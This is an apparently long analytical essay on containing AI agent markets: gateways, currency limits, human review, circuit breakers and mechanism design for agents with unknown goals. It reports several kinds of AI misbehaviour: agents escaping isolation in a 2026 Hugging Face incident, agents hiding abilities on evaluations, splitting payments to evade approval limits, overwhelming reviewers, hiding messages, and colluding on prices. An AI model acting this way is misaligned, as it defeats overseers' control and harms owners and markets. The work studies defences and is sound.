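*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev et al.) proposes giving agents outside data only through vetted gateways, because an attacker can hide instructions in a web page. If the agents need a weather forecast, for example, a gateway that delivers only 24 hourly temperatures leaves almost no room for instructions. But it also leaves out whatever its designers didn't think of, such as a notice that the power company will shut down a line for repairs, and it would let through a false temperature in the right format.

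Actions that leave the sandbox need checks too. Software can check actions that have a known safe range, for example by rejecting any heating setting below 12°C or above 24°C. An email to the electricity supplier has no such range, so a person or another AI system would have to read it.

Inside the sandbox, the agents could pay one another in their own currency. Tomašev and colleagues think this would partly insulate the rest of the economy from the agents' rapid trading. Owners could exchange the currency, under some human oversight, for ordinary money or for a budget of computing power or real-world actions. Suppose one token is worth $1 and the exchange converts at most 10,000 tokens a day. If a bug lets an agent create 500,000 tokens and an auditor finds it the next day, no more than $10,000 has left the sandbox.

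If owners fear that the exchange will close, they will all try to convert their tokens at once, and the fastest agents will use up the daily limit. Owners can also bypass the exchange, for example by trading tokens inside the sandbox for dollars paid outside it. And a separate currency limits only financial harm, since an agent can leak a password without spending anything.

Tomašev and colleagues would also divide the inside of the sandbox into sub-markets with firewalls between them. An agent that runs code could not directly call one that holds data, and would have to use a slow, monitored gateway. Splitting 1,000 agents into ten sub-markets of 100 cuts the number of pairs that can exchange messages directly from 499,500 to 49,500, so malicious instructions have fewer ways to spread. Agents also find it harder to pool their skills, which a designer who fears a patchwork AGI would want,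 but the gateways also slow honest work that needs both code and data. Separate currencies can similarly isolate losses.

### What one reviewer can approve

Some actions, such as buying a $20,000 battery, would need a person's approval. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each request and works eight hours without a break can handle 240 requests a day.

One reviewer might be enough for a campus but not for a large market. Suppose 100,000 agents each make 50 transactions a day, 5 million in total. Approving them all would take more than 20,800 reviewers. If only 1% of the transactions were consequential enough to need approval, the platform would still need 209 reviewers.

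Tomašev and colleagues propose filtering the cases before people review them. AI overseers would monitor all transactions and flag suspicious ones. A second automated system could then place temporary holds and gather evidence. Human experts would see only the most complex, novel or high-stakes cases. If 1,000 cases a day reach people, five reviewers are enough. The market's safety depends mainly on the automated filters, because the reviewers never see what the filters miss.

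Agents can also learn to stay below a fixed limit. If every payment above $1,000 needs approval, an agent can send $10,000 without approval in eleven payments of about $909. A limit on each owner's weekly total would prevent this if the platform knows which agents belong to whom.

Tomašev and colleagues warn that a highly capable system might also overwhelm or manipulate the reviewers. If ten times as many requests arrive as usual, a reviewer who tries to clear them all has 12 seconds for each. The platform should let the extra requests wait and cap how many each owner can submit, so that one owner can't fill the queue.

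### The leakage problem

A perfectly sealed campus sandbox would be useless, because the agents could agree on an excellent heating plan but never change the heating. A sandbox that only printed recommendations would still affect the outside through the people who followed them. An agent market is valuable because it can affect the real world, but every channel through which it does so can also carry harm. Tomašev and colleagues call this tension the leakage problem.

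Whether to open a channel depends on the size of the possible loss as well as its probability. Suppose that letting the agents control the heating saves $1,000 a day, but a serious fault could freeze pipes across the campus and cost $500,000. Opening the channel is worthwhile if the chance of such a fault is below 1 in 500 per day.

The university would struggle to show in a pilot that the risk is so low. After 500 days without a fault, the daily risk could still be as high as 1 in 167, at 95% confidence. It would take about 1,500 days without a fault, more than four years, to lower that limit to 1 in 500.

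Now suppose that the check on temperature settings limits the worst possible loss to $20,000. The daily risk then only has to be below 1 in 20, and 59 days without a fault are enough to show that. Limiting the damage is a much easier way to justify an open channel than proving that damage is rare. The calculation assumes that the agents and the weather stay the same after the pilot, so a summer trial would provide little evidence about the risk of frozen pipes.

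### Circuit breakers

Some failures happen too fast for reviewers to intervene. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of the 2010 "flash crash", a sudden and severe stock market collapse that researchers generally attribute to automated trading programs. The programs reacted to one another faster than people could respond. A similar crash among AI agents could spread to the human economy if the border between the two were permeable enough.

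Stock exchanges use circuit breakers, which halt trading after a large fall in prices. Tomašev and colleagues propose them for agent markets, with a wider range of triggers. The triggers include a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of resources, and a surge in new tools that agents create.

The platform's response would grow with the danger. Suppose a market normally has 1,000 transactions a minute. At 3,000, the platform could raise transaction fees, like the taxes on messages discussed earlier. At 10,000, it could limit how often the busiest agents may act, and at 30,000 it could pause everything except essential services. If activity doubles every ten seconds, it passes all three thresholds within 50 seconds, so software has to make these decisions.

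Stopping an agent may not stop its work, because the agent may have passed tasks to other agents. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the platform to track delegated tasks so that it can interrupt them too. Full activity would resume only after the problem had been identified through analysis and, if necessary, contained.

Reopening a market after a pause is also risky, because agents may all submit the orders they have been holding back. US exchanges halted trading four times in March 2020, for 15 minutes each time, and *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that volatility rose immediately after trading resumed. An agent platform could reopen its sub-markets one at a time to limit the volatility.

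### The rush before a halt

A circuit breaker can also hasten the crisis it is meant to contain. A trader who fears being locked in may sell early, which pushes prices down and brings the halt closer. Economists call this the magnet effect.

*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models the effect by comparing a market with and without a circuit breaker. In the model, volatility rose drastically and trading surged as prices approached the trigger, which made a halt more likely. The paper's analysis of market data supported these predictions. According to MIT Sloan, the circuit breaker also generally lowered prices in the model.

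The halts of March 2020 are harder to interpret. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices seemed to fall faster as they neared the 7% trigger, as the magnet effect predicts. But bad news about the pandemic could also have caused the faster fall, and on three of the four days the market then stayed near that level for most of the day. WFE, the stock exchanges' trade association, found that traders tended to hold back just before the halts and that prices steadied afterwards. The association has an interest in defending its members' rules, but *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* also concluded that the halts helped stabilise the market.

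China had a worse experience with circuit breakers in January 2016. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* found that halts on two days failed to calm the market and delayed price adjustment. Evidence on the magnet effect remains disputed, as Sifat and Mohamad (2020) describe in *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets*. The effect probably depends on the design of the halt and on who is trading.

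AI agents might be more prone than human traders to rush to sell before a pause, because they can monitor the distance to the trigger continuously and act at once. Suppose an agent would lose 10 if a pause began while it still held its tokens, but only 2 by selling early. It is better off selling once the chance of a pause is above 20%, and its sale raises that chance for everyone else. If the platform lets agents complete urgent orders during a pause, reducing the loss from 10 to 4, the agent has no reason to sell early until the chance is above 50%.

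*Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* reports that, in a mathematical model, basing trading halts on volatility instead of a price level weakens the magnet effect. Tomašev and colleagues recommend keeping the triggers secret and changing them over time. This would make it harder for agents to time a rush to sell, although those trying to avoid a halt might sell even earlier.

Graduated responses could create several magnet effects at once. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) examined a small group of stocks that had their own price limits. By one measure, the pull towards those limits was six times as strong when the whole market came within 3% of its circuit breaker. In an agent market, a limit on one sub-market could likewise cause a bigger rush when a general pause seems near, so designers should test the two together.

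Circuit breakers also respond only to what they measure. An agent that sends one message containing a patient's medical records would not trip an alarm for unusual trading.

### When isolation fails

Gateways, exchange limits and approvals work only if agents can't get around them. The agents in the July 2026 security evaluation were supposed to be isolated, but they communicated with one another and reached Hugging Face's systems, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards for the evaluation and that it acknowledged early signals could have led to a faster response.

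A campus heating agent would be less skilled at breaking into computers and have less reason to try. But OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable capabilities soon, and a large population has many chances to escape. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance per day of finding a way out, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds within 30 days is 95%. If the agents can communicate, one success may be enough for all of them to get out.

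Designers should plan for the border to fail. Monitoring is easier where the rules allow no contact, because a single message between agents that should be isolated is reason to stop both and investigate, while one more message in a busy market means little. The monitoring system needs the authority to stop and investigate agents without waiting for a person. OpenAI likewise calls for safeguards that operate as fast as the agents do.

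Compartments give less protection if they share a weakness. If they all run the same gateway software, for example, one flaw may open them all.

The campus pilot needed only 59 days because a software check limited the worst possible loss to $20,000. If an agent can bypass that check, the worst possible loss is $500,000 again. A mechanical thermostat that turns on the heating before the pipes freeze would still limit the loss, because no agent could switch it off remotely. For the agent currency, the university's bank could enforce the $10,000 daily limit on its own systems, so an agent would have to defeat the bank's security as well as the sandbox's.

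## Mechanisms for agents with unknown goals and abilities

The platform in the errand example knew that both robots wanted money for their owners and could only name a price, though it didn't know what the errand was worth to either of them. A university that lets an outside agent run its heating may know much less about that agent's goals and abilities. Training shapes an agent's goals in ways its developer can't fully determine, and developers find out what a model can do only by testing it.

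In an auction, the auctioneer hands over the item, so a bidder can cheat only by lying. An AI agent also takes actions itself, so it can tell the truth about itself and still not do what the designer asked. A mechanism for such agents has to secure both honesty and obedience.

Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, develop a theory for agents whose goals and abilities are unknown. They treat an AI agent as economists treat a bidder in an auction, whose choices the auctioneer can steer without knowing how the bidder's brain works. An agent's "preferences" can be whatever its training reinforced, or a compact description of its consistent choices. The paper is preliminary and contains theorems about simplified models but no experiments, so its results don't show how a deployed system would behave.

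### Correcting a known bias

Most of the paper's examples use one small model. The right action, θ, depends on circumstances that the agent can observe and the designer can't. The agent prefers θ + *b*, where *b* is its bias. In the heating example, if the right setting today is 18°C and the agent has a bias of 3 degrees towards rooms that are too warm, it chooses 21°C. The designer's loss is the square of the error, here 9.

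If the agent chooses *a*, its own payoff is −(*a* − θ − *b*)². The designer can add a reward of −2*b*(*a* − θ), a charge of 6 for each degree above the right setting. The sum simplifies to

−(*a* − θ)² − *b*²,

which is highest when *a* equals θ.

The designer can create the same incentives as this reward without learning θ afterwards. A flat charge of 6 per degree on the thermostat, or −2*ba*, differs from the reward only by an amount that the agent's choice can't affect. The table shows the agent's payoffs when 18°C is right.

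| Setting | Agent's own payoff | Charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17°C | −16 | 102 | −118 |
| 18°C | −9 | 108 | −117 |
| 19°C | −4 | 114 | −118 |
| 21°C | 0 | 126 | −126 |

On a day when 20°C is right, the same charge leads the agent to choose 20°C.

The designer does need to know *b* and see the setting. If it uses an estimate *b̂*, the agent chooses θ + *b* − *b̂*, which leaves a loss of (*b* − *b̂*)². When *b* = 3, an estimate of 2 cuts the loss from 9 to 1, but an estimate of 7 raises it to 16, so a bad estimate can be worse than no reward.

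The agent must also care about the reward as much as the designer expects. If it cares half as much, the charge of 6 works like a charge of 3, and the agent overheats by 1.5 degrees. If it doesn't care about the reward at all, the loss stays at 9.

A charge that depends only on the chosen setting cannot correct every goal. Suppose a contrary agent wants 20°C on a mild day, when 17°C is right, and 17°C on a cold day, when 20°C is right. The reward for 17°C must be at least 9 higher than the reward for 20°C on the mild day, and at least 9 lower on the cold day. No fixed set of rewards can do both, so the designer can pay the agent correctly only after learning which kind of day it was.

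Bergemann and colleagues turn this reasoning into a general test. Rewards that depend only on the action can get an agent to follow a policy if and only if swapping the prescribed actions among the situations it might face would not increase its total payoff across them.

### Types and evaluations

The theory gathers everything the designer doesn't know about an agent into the agent's type: its goals, its beliefs, the actions it can take and the information it can obtain. The agent knows its own type, and the interaction runs as follows:

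1. The agent makes a report about its type.
2. The mechanism recommends a plan and sets a reward for each possible action. An infinitely negative reward stands for a prohibition.
3. The agent learns more about the situation it faces.
4. The agent takes any action it is able to take, and receives its own payoff plus the reward.

A report can be an interview, a test score, a proposed action submitted for approval or a record from a trial period. The policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI that tie a model's deployment to its evaluation results are mechanisms in this sense. The theory can apply even if the agent isn't scheming, because training that repeatedly selects for higher reward can produce the same behaviour.

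An agent can hide its ability to solve hard programming problems by leaving them unsolved, but it can't fake an ability it lacks, because it would have no solution to hand in. A high score therefore proves ability, while a low score may mean either inability or reluctance. Agents can't prove their goals in the same way, since an agent that prefers rooms warmer than people want them can claim to prefer the temperature people want.

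### What the revelation principle permits

The revelation principle greatly narrows a designer's search through the endless possible arrangements of questionnaires, menus and tests. A direct mechanism, in which each agent reports its type honestly and then follows the recommended plan, can reach any equilibrium outcome that an arrangement with one round of communication can reach.

The proof builds the direct mechanism from the original arrangement. Suppose able agents offered a menu of contracts pick one that lets them spend up to $900. In the direct mechanism, each agent reports its type and gets the contract that type would have picked. If an agent could gain by lying about its type, it could also have gained by picking the other type's contract from the menu, so the original choices would not have been an equilibrium.

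Because agents can't fake abilities they lack, the designer has to deter only the lies an agent could back up. But the designer must also deter agents from combining a lie with disobedience, such as by understating their ability and then ignoring the plan meant for less able agents.

The revelation principle lets the designer search only among mechanisms in which agents do best by reporting truthfully. If none of these achieves some outcome, no other mechanism will. The principle does not give agents a reason to answer existing evaluations truthfully, and it assumes that the designer commits in advance to how it will use each report.

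### When evaluations are worth running

Suppose an agent makes purchases for a company. The right amount to spend is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $1,000, and the agent wants to spend a fixed sum more than that. Its ability is the largest purchase it can handle. The company can't see the right amount, but it can set a spending limit after testing the agent.

The best limit equals the average right amount among the purchases it restricts. For an able agent that overspends by $400, the best limit is $600. That limit restricts every purchase whose right amount is above $200, and those amounts average $600. The table applies this rule to two hypothetical pairs of agents.

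| | Can handle | Overspends by | Best limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1, less able agent | $700 | $400 | $600 |
| Pair 1, abler agent | $1,000 | $100 | $900 |
| Pair 2, less able agent | $800 | $100 | $800 |
| Pair 2, abler agent | $1,000 | $400 | $600 |

In pair 1, the more able agent is less biased. It would lose by hiding its ability, because its limit would fall from $900 to $600. The less able agent would like the higher limit but can't pass the test for it. The company does as well as if it knew everything about both agents.

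In pair 2 the abler agent is more biased. If the company offered the limits in the table, that agent would pretend to be less able in order to get the $800 limit. The company can't prevent this, so the evaluation doesn't help it, and its best policy is to set one limit for both agents, about $708 if the two are equally common. Bergemann and colleagues also cover a mixed case, in which agents of middling ability are the most biased. The designer then gives those agents a common limit and gives a higher one to agents that prove they are very able.

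These results assume that an agent's ability determines its bias and that the designer knows the relationship between them. If two equally able agents had different biases, both would pass the same test. Whether more able AI agents are more or less biased is an empirical question.

Commitment matters most in pair 2. Under a common limit, neither agent has a reason to hide its ability. But once the test has shown which agent is more capable, the company would like to cut that agent's limit to $600. If the agent expects this, it will hide its ability, so the company gets honest results only if it promises not to use them to cut the limit.

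### Less bias or more certainty

A developer may have to choose between a training method that lowers average bias and one that leaves less doubt about the bias. Bergemann and colleagues call the average bias "mean alignment" and use "interpretability" to mean how little the bias might vary around that average. They assume that every agent can handle any purchase, and that the designer knows the average and the spread but can't verify anything an agent says about its goals. Under these assumptions, and within the range of biases they consider, a single limit is at least as good as any menu of permissions.

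With purchases of up to $1,000, the best limit is $1,000 minus the square root of the average squared bias. The average squared bias equals the square of the mean bias plus the variance. An agent that always overspends by $300 should have a limit of $700. So should an agent that is equally likely to overspend by $60 or $420, because its mean bias is $240, the standard deviation is $180, and 240² + 180² = 300². A lower mean bias and greater certainty about the bias are therefore substitutes, because either can justify the same higher limit.

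They are complements, meaning each is worth more when the designer also has the other. The table gives the expected squared error, in squared dollars, under the best limit.

| Average overspend | Bias known exactly | Bias $100 above or below average |
|---|---|---|
| $300 | 54,000 | 54,918 |
| $100 | 8,667 | 15,448 |

Removing the designer's uncertainty about the agent reduces the loss by 918 when the average bias is $300 and by 6,781 when it is $100. A badly biased agent already works under a tight spending limit, which prevents most of the loss that uncertainty could cause. A better-aligned agent has more freedom, so uncertainty about it causes a larger loss. Without a spending limit, removing the uncertainty would reduce the loss by 10,000 in either case.

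In some cases in the model, more uncertainty lowers the loss, because the limit restrains heavy overspenders while mild ones use their freedom well. That result depends on the narrow definition of interpretability, which compares training methods by how wide a range of possible biases they leave. A researcher who could read a particular agent's actual bias could set a limit for that agent, which would never leave the designer worse off.

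### Agents that discipline one another

With two or more agents, a designer can check each report against the others. Suppose a university can buy a battery only if its two agents both release funds. Half the time the battery is worth buying, and both agents find favourable evidence. The rest of the time, one of them, chosen at random, finds unfavourable evidence. The university wants to buy only if both find favourable evidence, but each agent always wants to buy.

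An agent with favourable evidence thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other agent's evidence is also favourable, while an agent with unfavourable evidence is certain that the other's is favourable. Peer scoring uses this difference by rewarding each report according to how well the beliefs an agent would hold if the report were true predict the other agent's report.

| | Other reports favourable | Other reports unfavourable |
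|---|---|---|
| Agent reports favourable | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Agent reports unfavourable | 1 | −1 |

If the other agent is honest, an agent with favourable evidence expects 5/9 from telling the truth and 1/3 from lying. With unfavourable evidence, it expects 1 from telling the truth and 7/9 from lying. In both cases, it expects 2/9 more from telling the truth. The university adds a charge that cancels each agent's preference for buying, and it allows only the action that the reports call for.

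Bergemann and colleagues prove that a reward of this kind can implement any rule the agents can carry out. The result depends on very strong assumptions. The designer must know what each type of agent believes about the others, and no two types may hold the same beliefs. Rewards must also have no upper limit. For example, if a lie gained an agent 1,000 and honesty improved its score by only 2/9, the designer would have to multiply the scores by at least 4,500. That may be possible when the reward is a number in a training process, but not when it is money. In the general version, the reward also depends on θ, so the designer must observe θ.

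The theorem guarantees that an honest equilibrium exists, but not that the agents will reach it. In the battery example, the same scores support an equilibrium in which one agent always reports favourable evidence, the other always reports unfavourable evidence, and the university never buys a battery. The theorem also covers only deviations by one agent at a time, not collusion.

Tian (2026), in *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments*, points out another limit. If types vary continuously, an agent can tell a very small lie. Suppose a lie of size *x* gains the agent *x* and lowers its score by 100*x*². A lie of 0.005 is then profitable, because it gains the agent 0.005 and lowers its score by only 0.0025. Raising the weight on the scores makes the profitable lies smaller but never eliminates them, though this hardly matters where small lies do little harm.

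Some experimental evidence supports scoring reports this way. Bergemann and colleagues cite work by Qiu, Carroll and Allen, who used peer scores to train a language model and restored most of the accuracy it had lost through deceptive fine-tuning. The experiment concerned truthful answers and did not test whether peer scores make agents obey.

A designer can also link the agents' rewards to one another's actions. Suppose two agents each heat half of a building that should be at 18°C throughout. Without intervention, one overheats its half by 3 degrees and the other underheats its half by 3, but the designer doesn't know the size of these errors. The designer penalizes each agent by 4.5 times the square of the difference between their settings. The agents then settle at 18.3°C and 17.7°C, and the sum of their squared errors falls from 18 to 0.18. A larger penalty would bring both settings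 even closer to 18°C.

This works because the two biases are equal and opposite. If both agents overheated by 3 degrees, they would agree on 21°C and pay nothing. If one overheated by 3 and the other underheated by 1, they would settle at 19.2°C and 18.8°C, around the average of what they want. Bergemann and colleagues can correct for unequal biases with a more complicated reward, but the designer must know exactly which bias in one agent is paired with which opposing bias in the other. Two agents built on the same model may well be biased in the same direction, in which case this method would not help.

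### A weaker overseer with a menu

An overseer may be unable to do an agent's job but still able to tell what the agent wants. Suppose the right heating setting is equally likely to be anywhere from 14°C to 22°C. The overseer can't tell which setting is right, but it can observe the heating agent's bias. The overseer prefers rooms 1°C warmer than the right setting. The table gives the designer's expected loss for three levels of authority.

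| What the overseer may do | Heating agent overheats by 3 | Heating agent is unbiased |
|---|---|---|
| Approve the agent or fix the setting at 18°C | 9 | 0 |
| Choose which settings the agent may use | 5.67 | 0.33 |
| Choose the agent's reward | 1 | 1 |

An overseer with full control of the biased agent's reward deducts 4 per degree from it instead of 6. This replaces the agent's bias with the overseer's own and leaves the rooms 1 degree too warm. If 5% of heating agents overheat and the rest are unbiased, the designer does best to let the overseer only approve or reject. The designer should let the overseer choose the permitted settings at 10% and set the reward at 20%.

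Bergemann and colleagues then prove that a well-chosen menu of rewards can remove the overseer's bias from the outcome. The menu has one reward for each bias the agent might have, and the overseer picks one. Each reward includes the flat charge that would correct that bias. It also allows two extreme settings, on terms that tempt the agent only if the charge doesn't match its true bias. If the overseer's own bias is at most 1 degree, the extreme settings must be just above 27.1°C and just below 8.9°C.

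Suppose the overseer picks the reward meant for a bias of 2 when the agent's bias is 3. The overseer gets its extra degree of warmth on most days, but on the one day in eight when the right setting is above 21°C, the agent heats the rooms to more than 27°C. The overseer loses more from this than it gains on the other days, so it chooses the correct reward, and the agent then chooses exactly the right setting. The designer needs to know only an upper limit on the overseer's bias.

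The proof assumes the overseer measures the agent's bias without error. If an honest overseer underestimated it by half a degree, the agent would overheat the rooms to 27°C on about one day in 16. The extreme settings must also be available, so the safety check described earlier, which rejects any setting below 12°C or above 24°C, would remove the threat that keeps the overseer honest. A designer who can't tolerate an occasional extreme action should prefer the hard limit and accept some bias.

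### What the reward leaves out

All these mechanisms take the designer's goal as given. In the heating model, the designer cares only about the squared temperature error. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) starts instead from the problem that nobody can write the goal down in full. It compares a reward function to an employment contract, which would have to cover every situation to align a worker perfectly.

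Real contracts never cover every case, and the reasons carry over to AI. People don't think of everything, covering more cases takes effort, and some things that matter can't be verified by whoever enforces the contract or can't yet be built into a reward. Designers may also leave gaps on purpose because they expect to know more later. The paper concludes that wrongly specified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

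Measuring one part of a job better can then make the whole job worse. Suppose an agent has ten hours to produce the report on 40 companies, and the report's value is the hours spent on figures times the hours spent on the assessment. Without a bonus, the agent spends five hours on each, for a value of 25. If it earns a bonus for each correct figure, which a program can check, it might spend nine hours on figures and one on the assessment, for a value of 9. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom used this argument to support paying teachers a fixed salary instead of rewarding test scores. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a self-driving car might likewise need weaker rewards for speed, because cooperation with other drivers is hard to reward.

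Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example is a robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room. When a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. A human worker with the same contract would walk around it, because law and custom also apply and the worker would expect to pay for a broken vase, lose the job or feel ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need to draw on such outside norms. They consider listing the norms in advance as impossible as writing a complete contract, so an agent would have to be able to work out what a community's rules imply in a new situation. For example, it may be right to break the vase if the boxes hold urgent medical supplies.

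Bergemann and colleagues show how to bring an agent with a different goal closer to the stated one, while Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain why the stated goal will itself be incomplete. For example, a perfectly obedient heating agent could keep a laboratory at the stated temperature while the samples in it spoiled.

### Dealings that last

The theory so far covers one report and one action, although the action can be a long sequence of steps. Tian extends it to relationships in which goals and abilities change, the designer may not see what the agent does, and current results affect later permissions. The model separates what an agent can do from what the designer authorises it to do, so future authorisation can serve as a reward.

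A version of the revelation principle still holds, but the designer must deter more kinds of deviation. An agent might lie this month, act on the lie, and report something different next month when it has learned more. The mechanism must therefore make honesty and obedience the agent's best choice after every possible history.

One of Tian's applications gives a reason for increasing an agent's autonomy in stages. Only the agent knows how much it values control, and half of any initial difference between agents persists into the next period. Suppose that value stays at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. For one choice of the model's other parameters, a designer who knew this would grant 1.4 units of control from the start. A designer who doesn't know it grants 0.6, then 1.0, 1.2 and 1.3, because the agent's initial private knowledge matters less over time. If the designer can offer only limited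 rewards for hidden effort, the sequence might be 0.6, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.05, and control would never rise above 1.1.

In this model, money passes between the agent and the designer, and the agent can decline to take part. The designer delays handing over control because agents could understate how much they value control and so keep too much of the gain. A safety engineer would instead argue for staged autonomy as a guard against harm, which plays no part in this example. If rewards cost the designer nothing, as in the peer-scoring theorem, the designer no longer has this reason to delay.

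Tian also finds that better monitoring never hurts a designer who can ignore the evidence, but that making all the evidence public can hurt. Public evidence affects later permissions, and the agent takes this into account when deciding how to act now. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe a related result about human organisations, in which an employee may do more to learn the job if the boss stays too uninformed to interfere.

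Commitment is a stronger assumption over many periods. Tian's designer fixes at the start how the mechanism will respond to every possible history. That is close to the complete contract that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider impossible, and they expect designers to revise rewards as they learn. But if the company can revise its mechanism, the more capable purchasing agent in pair 2 again has reason to hide that it can handle $1,000, because the company may later use that knowledge to cut its limit to $600.

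## Collusion between agents

Under an incentive-compatible rule, no agent gains by deviating alone, but two agents may still gain by deviating together. Suppose agents X and Y bid in a second-price auction for an hour on a fast processor, which is worth 9 to X's owner and 7 to Y's. If both bid honestly, X wins, pays 7 and gains 2, while Y gains nothing. If Y instead agrees to stay out for a payment of 3, X wins at a price of 0 and gains 6 after paying Y. Both owners are better off, and the seller receives nothing instead of 7.

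Y has no reason to break this agreement, because if it took the 3 and still bid 7, it would lose to X's bid of 9. A first-price auction, in which the winner pays its own bid, makes the agreement harder to keep. X would save money only by bidding low, and if it bid 1, Y could bid 1.10 and gain 5.90. The seller can also set a minimum price. With a minimum of 5, the agreement saves the pair only 2 instead of 7, but the seller sells nothing when both agents value the hour at less than 5.

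X and Y made an explicit agreement, which left messages and a payment that an investigator could find. Agents that meet repeatedly can also collude tacitly, by watching each other's prices and responding to cuts. Copies of one model may not need to watch each other. If two shops give the same model the same costs and ask it for a price, both may get the same high answer. Whether that counts as collusion is debatable, but customers pay more either way. According to *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026), language models can also hide messages in ordinary text.

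### Pricing experiments

The best-known early evidence of tacit collusion between algorithms comes from Calvano and colleagues (2020). They used Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error how much each action earns. Competing programs learned to charge more than the competitive price, and to punish a rival's price cut before gradually raising prices again. But training took a long time, and competitors could easily exploit the programs, so it was doubtful that firms would use them.

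Language models need no such training. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent saw both firms' past prices and its own sales and profits. The agents could not communicate, as in the market-division experiments of Lin and colleagues. Nobody told them how demand worked or that their rival was a computer program.

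Both versions of the prompt told the agents to maximise long-run profit. The first added that they should not do anything to undermine profitability, while the second added that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales volume. In 21 runs of each, both versions led to prices above the competitive level. Prices were higher with the first version, and profits came close to those of a monopolist controlling both firms.

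In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the prompt that stressed profit. The table gives averages over the last 50 periods.

| | Price | Profit per firm |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | 1.47 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4, prompt that mentions undercutting | 1.69 | 28.6 |
| GPT-5.2, prompt that stresses profit | 1.79 | 27.2 |
| Monopoly | 1.92 | 33.8 |

Small changes in wording had effects that an owner would struggle to predict. When Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 to prefer earlier profits to later ones, prices hardly changed, and the agents' plans mentioned price wars more often. Economic theory suggests that such agents should collude less, because future punishment matters less to them. Asking the model directly doesn't help either, since ChatGPT replied to the researchers that it would not help a seller collude.

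Plans to avoid price wars were part of the cause. The researchers went back to early periods of completed runs, replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose its price again. This raised the price by 0.039 on average, about 9% of the gap between competition and monopoly. A sentence about undercutting lowered the price by 0.038.

Actual retaliation was mild. When a rival cut its price by 0.10, agents with the profit-stressing prompt lowered theirs by about 0.01 in the next period, which would not deter a seller that worked out the consequences. In this market, a firm that cut its price from 1.92 to 1.82 would raise its profit from 33.8 to 38.0 if its rival stayed at 1.92. If the rival responded at the estimated rate, its price would settle at about 1.90, and the firm would still earn 37.1. When the two firms used different prompts, the agent whose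 prompt mentioned undercutting charged less and earned more.

High prices may therefore have lasted because the agents seldom tried undercutting for long, rather than because undercutting failed. If enforcement is what defines a cartel, the evidence of collusion is weaker than it appears from the prices alone. But the estimate averages over mostly ordinary price changes, and a large cut might have provoked a stronger response.

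Fish and colleagues found a similar effect in first-price auctions, where two agents valued the item equally and learned after each round what bid would have won. When the agents were told in the prompt that lower bids bring higher profits, each earned 11.5% of the item's value on average, so the seller lost about 23% of that value. When they were told instead that higher bids win more often, they bid so high that they kept almost no profit. Bids in a first-price auction can therefore stay below competitive levels even though the format tempts bidders to break an agreement.

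Agents that can communicate may also make explicit agreements. Fish and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by the company Andon Labs, in which models running simulated shops colluded through the available communication channels.

### Cooperation between similar agents

If an agent in the prisoner's dilemma knows that its partner reasons exactly as it does, it may conclude that both will make the same choice and receive either 2 each for cooperating or 1 each for defecting. Evidential decision theory treats the agent's choice as evidence of what its partner will choose, so it recommends cooperating. Causal decision theory recommends defecting because one agent's choice does not cause the other's.

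*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to agents that are only partly similar. Let *b* be the chance that the partner would make the same switch as the agent. If both are defecting, an agent that switches to cooperation expects 2*b* instead of 1. If both are cooperating, an agent that switches to defection expects *b* + 3(1 − *b*), or 3 − 2*b*, instead of 2. In both cases, cooperation is better when *b* is above one half.

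In another test, nine models received a similarity score between 0% and 100% before playing a single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Six models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at 100%. The models' reasoning mostly concerned their own payoffs, with little mention of the partner's welfare.

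The same reasoning could support a cartel. In the earlier market with one good, two firms that each make 30 units earn 900 each. A firm that raises its output to 40 earns 1,000 if its rival stays at 30, but only 800 if the rival does the same. An agent that thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same therefore expects to earn less by raising output. Two such agents can keep output at 30 without exchanging messages or threatening later punishment.

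But current models are easily misled about similarity. Kundu and colleagues told five models that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 recognised that such a score means nothing, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100%. A dishonest agent could therefore invent a high score and then defect.

Scores based on real behaviour gave mixed results. Two models' average payoff was 1.73 out of a possible 2 when the score measured how often they agreed on moral questions, but 1.02 when it measured agreement on a difficult academic exam, barely more than if both had always defected. When the models instead judged their own similarity from each other's exam answers and reasoning, they rated it much higher, and the payoff rose to 1.62.

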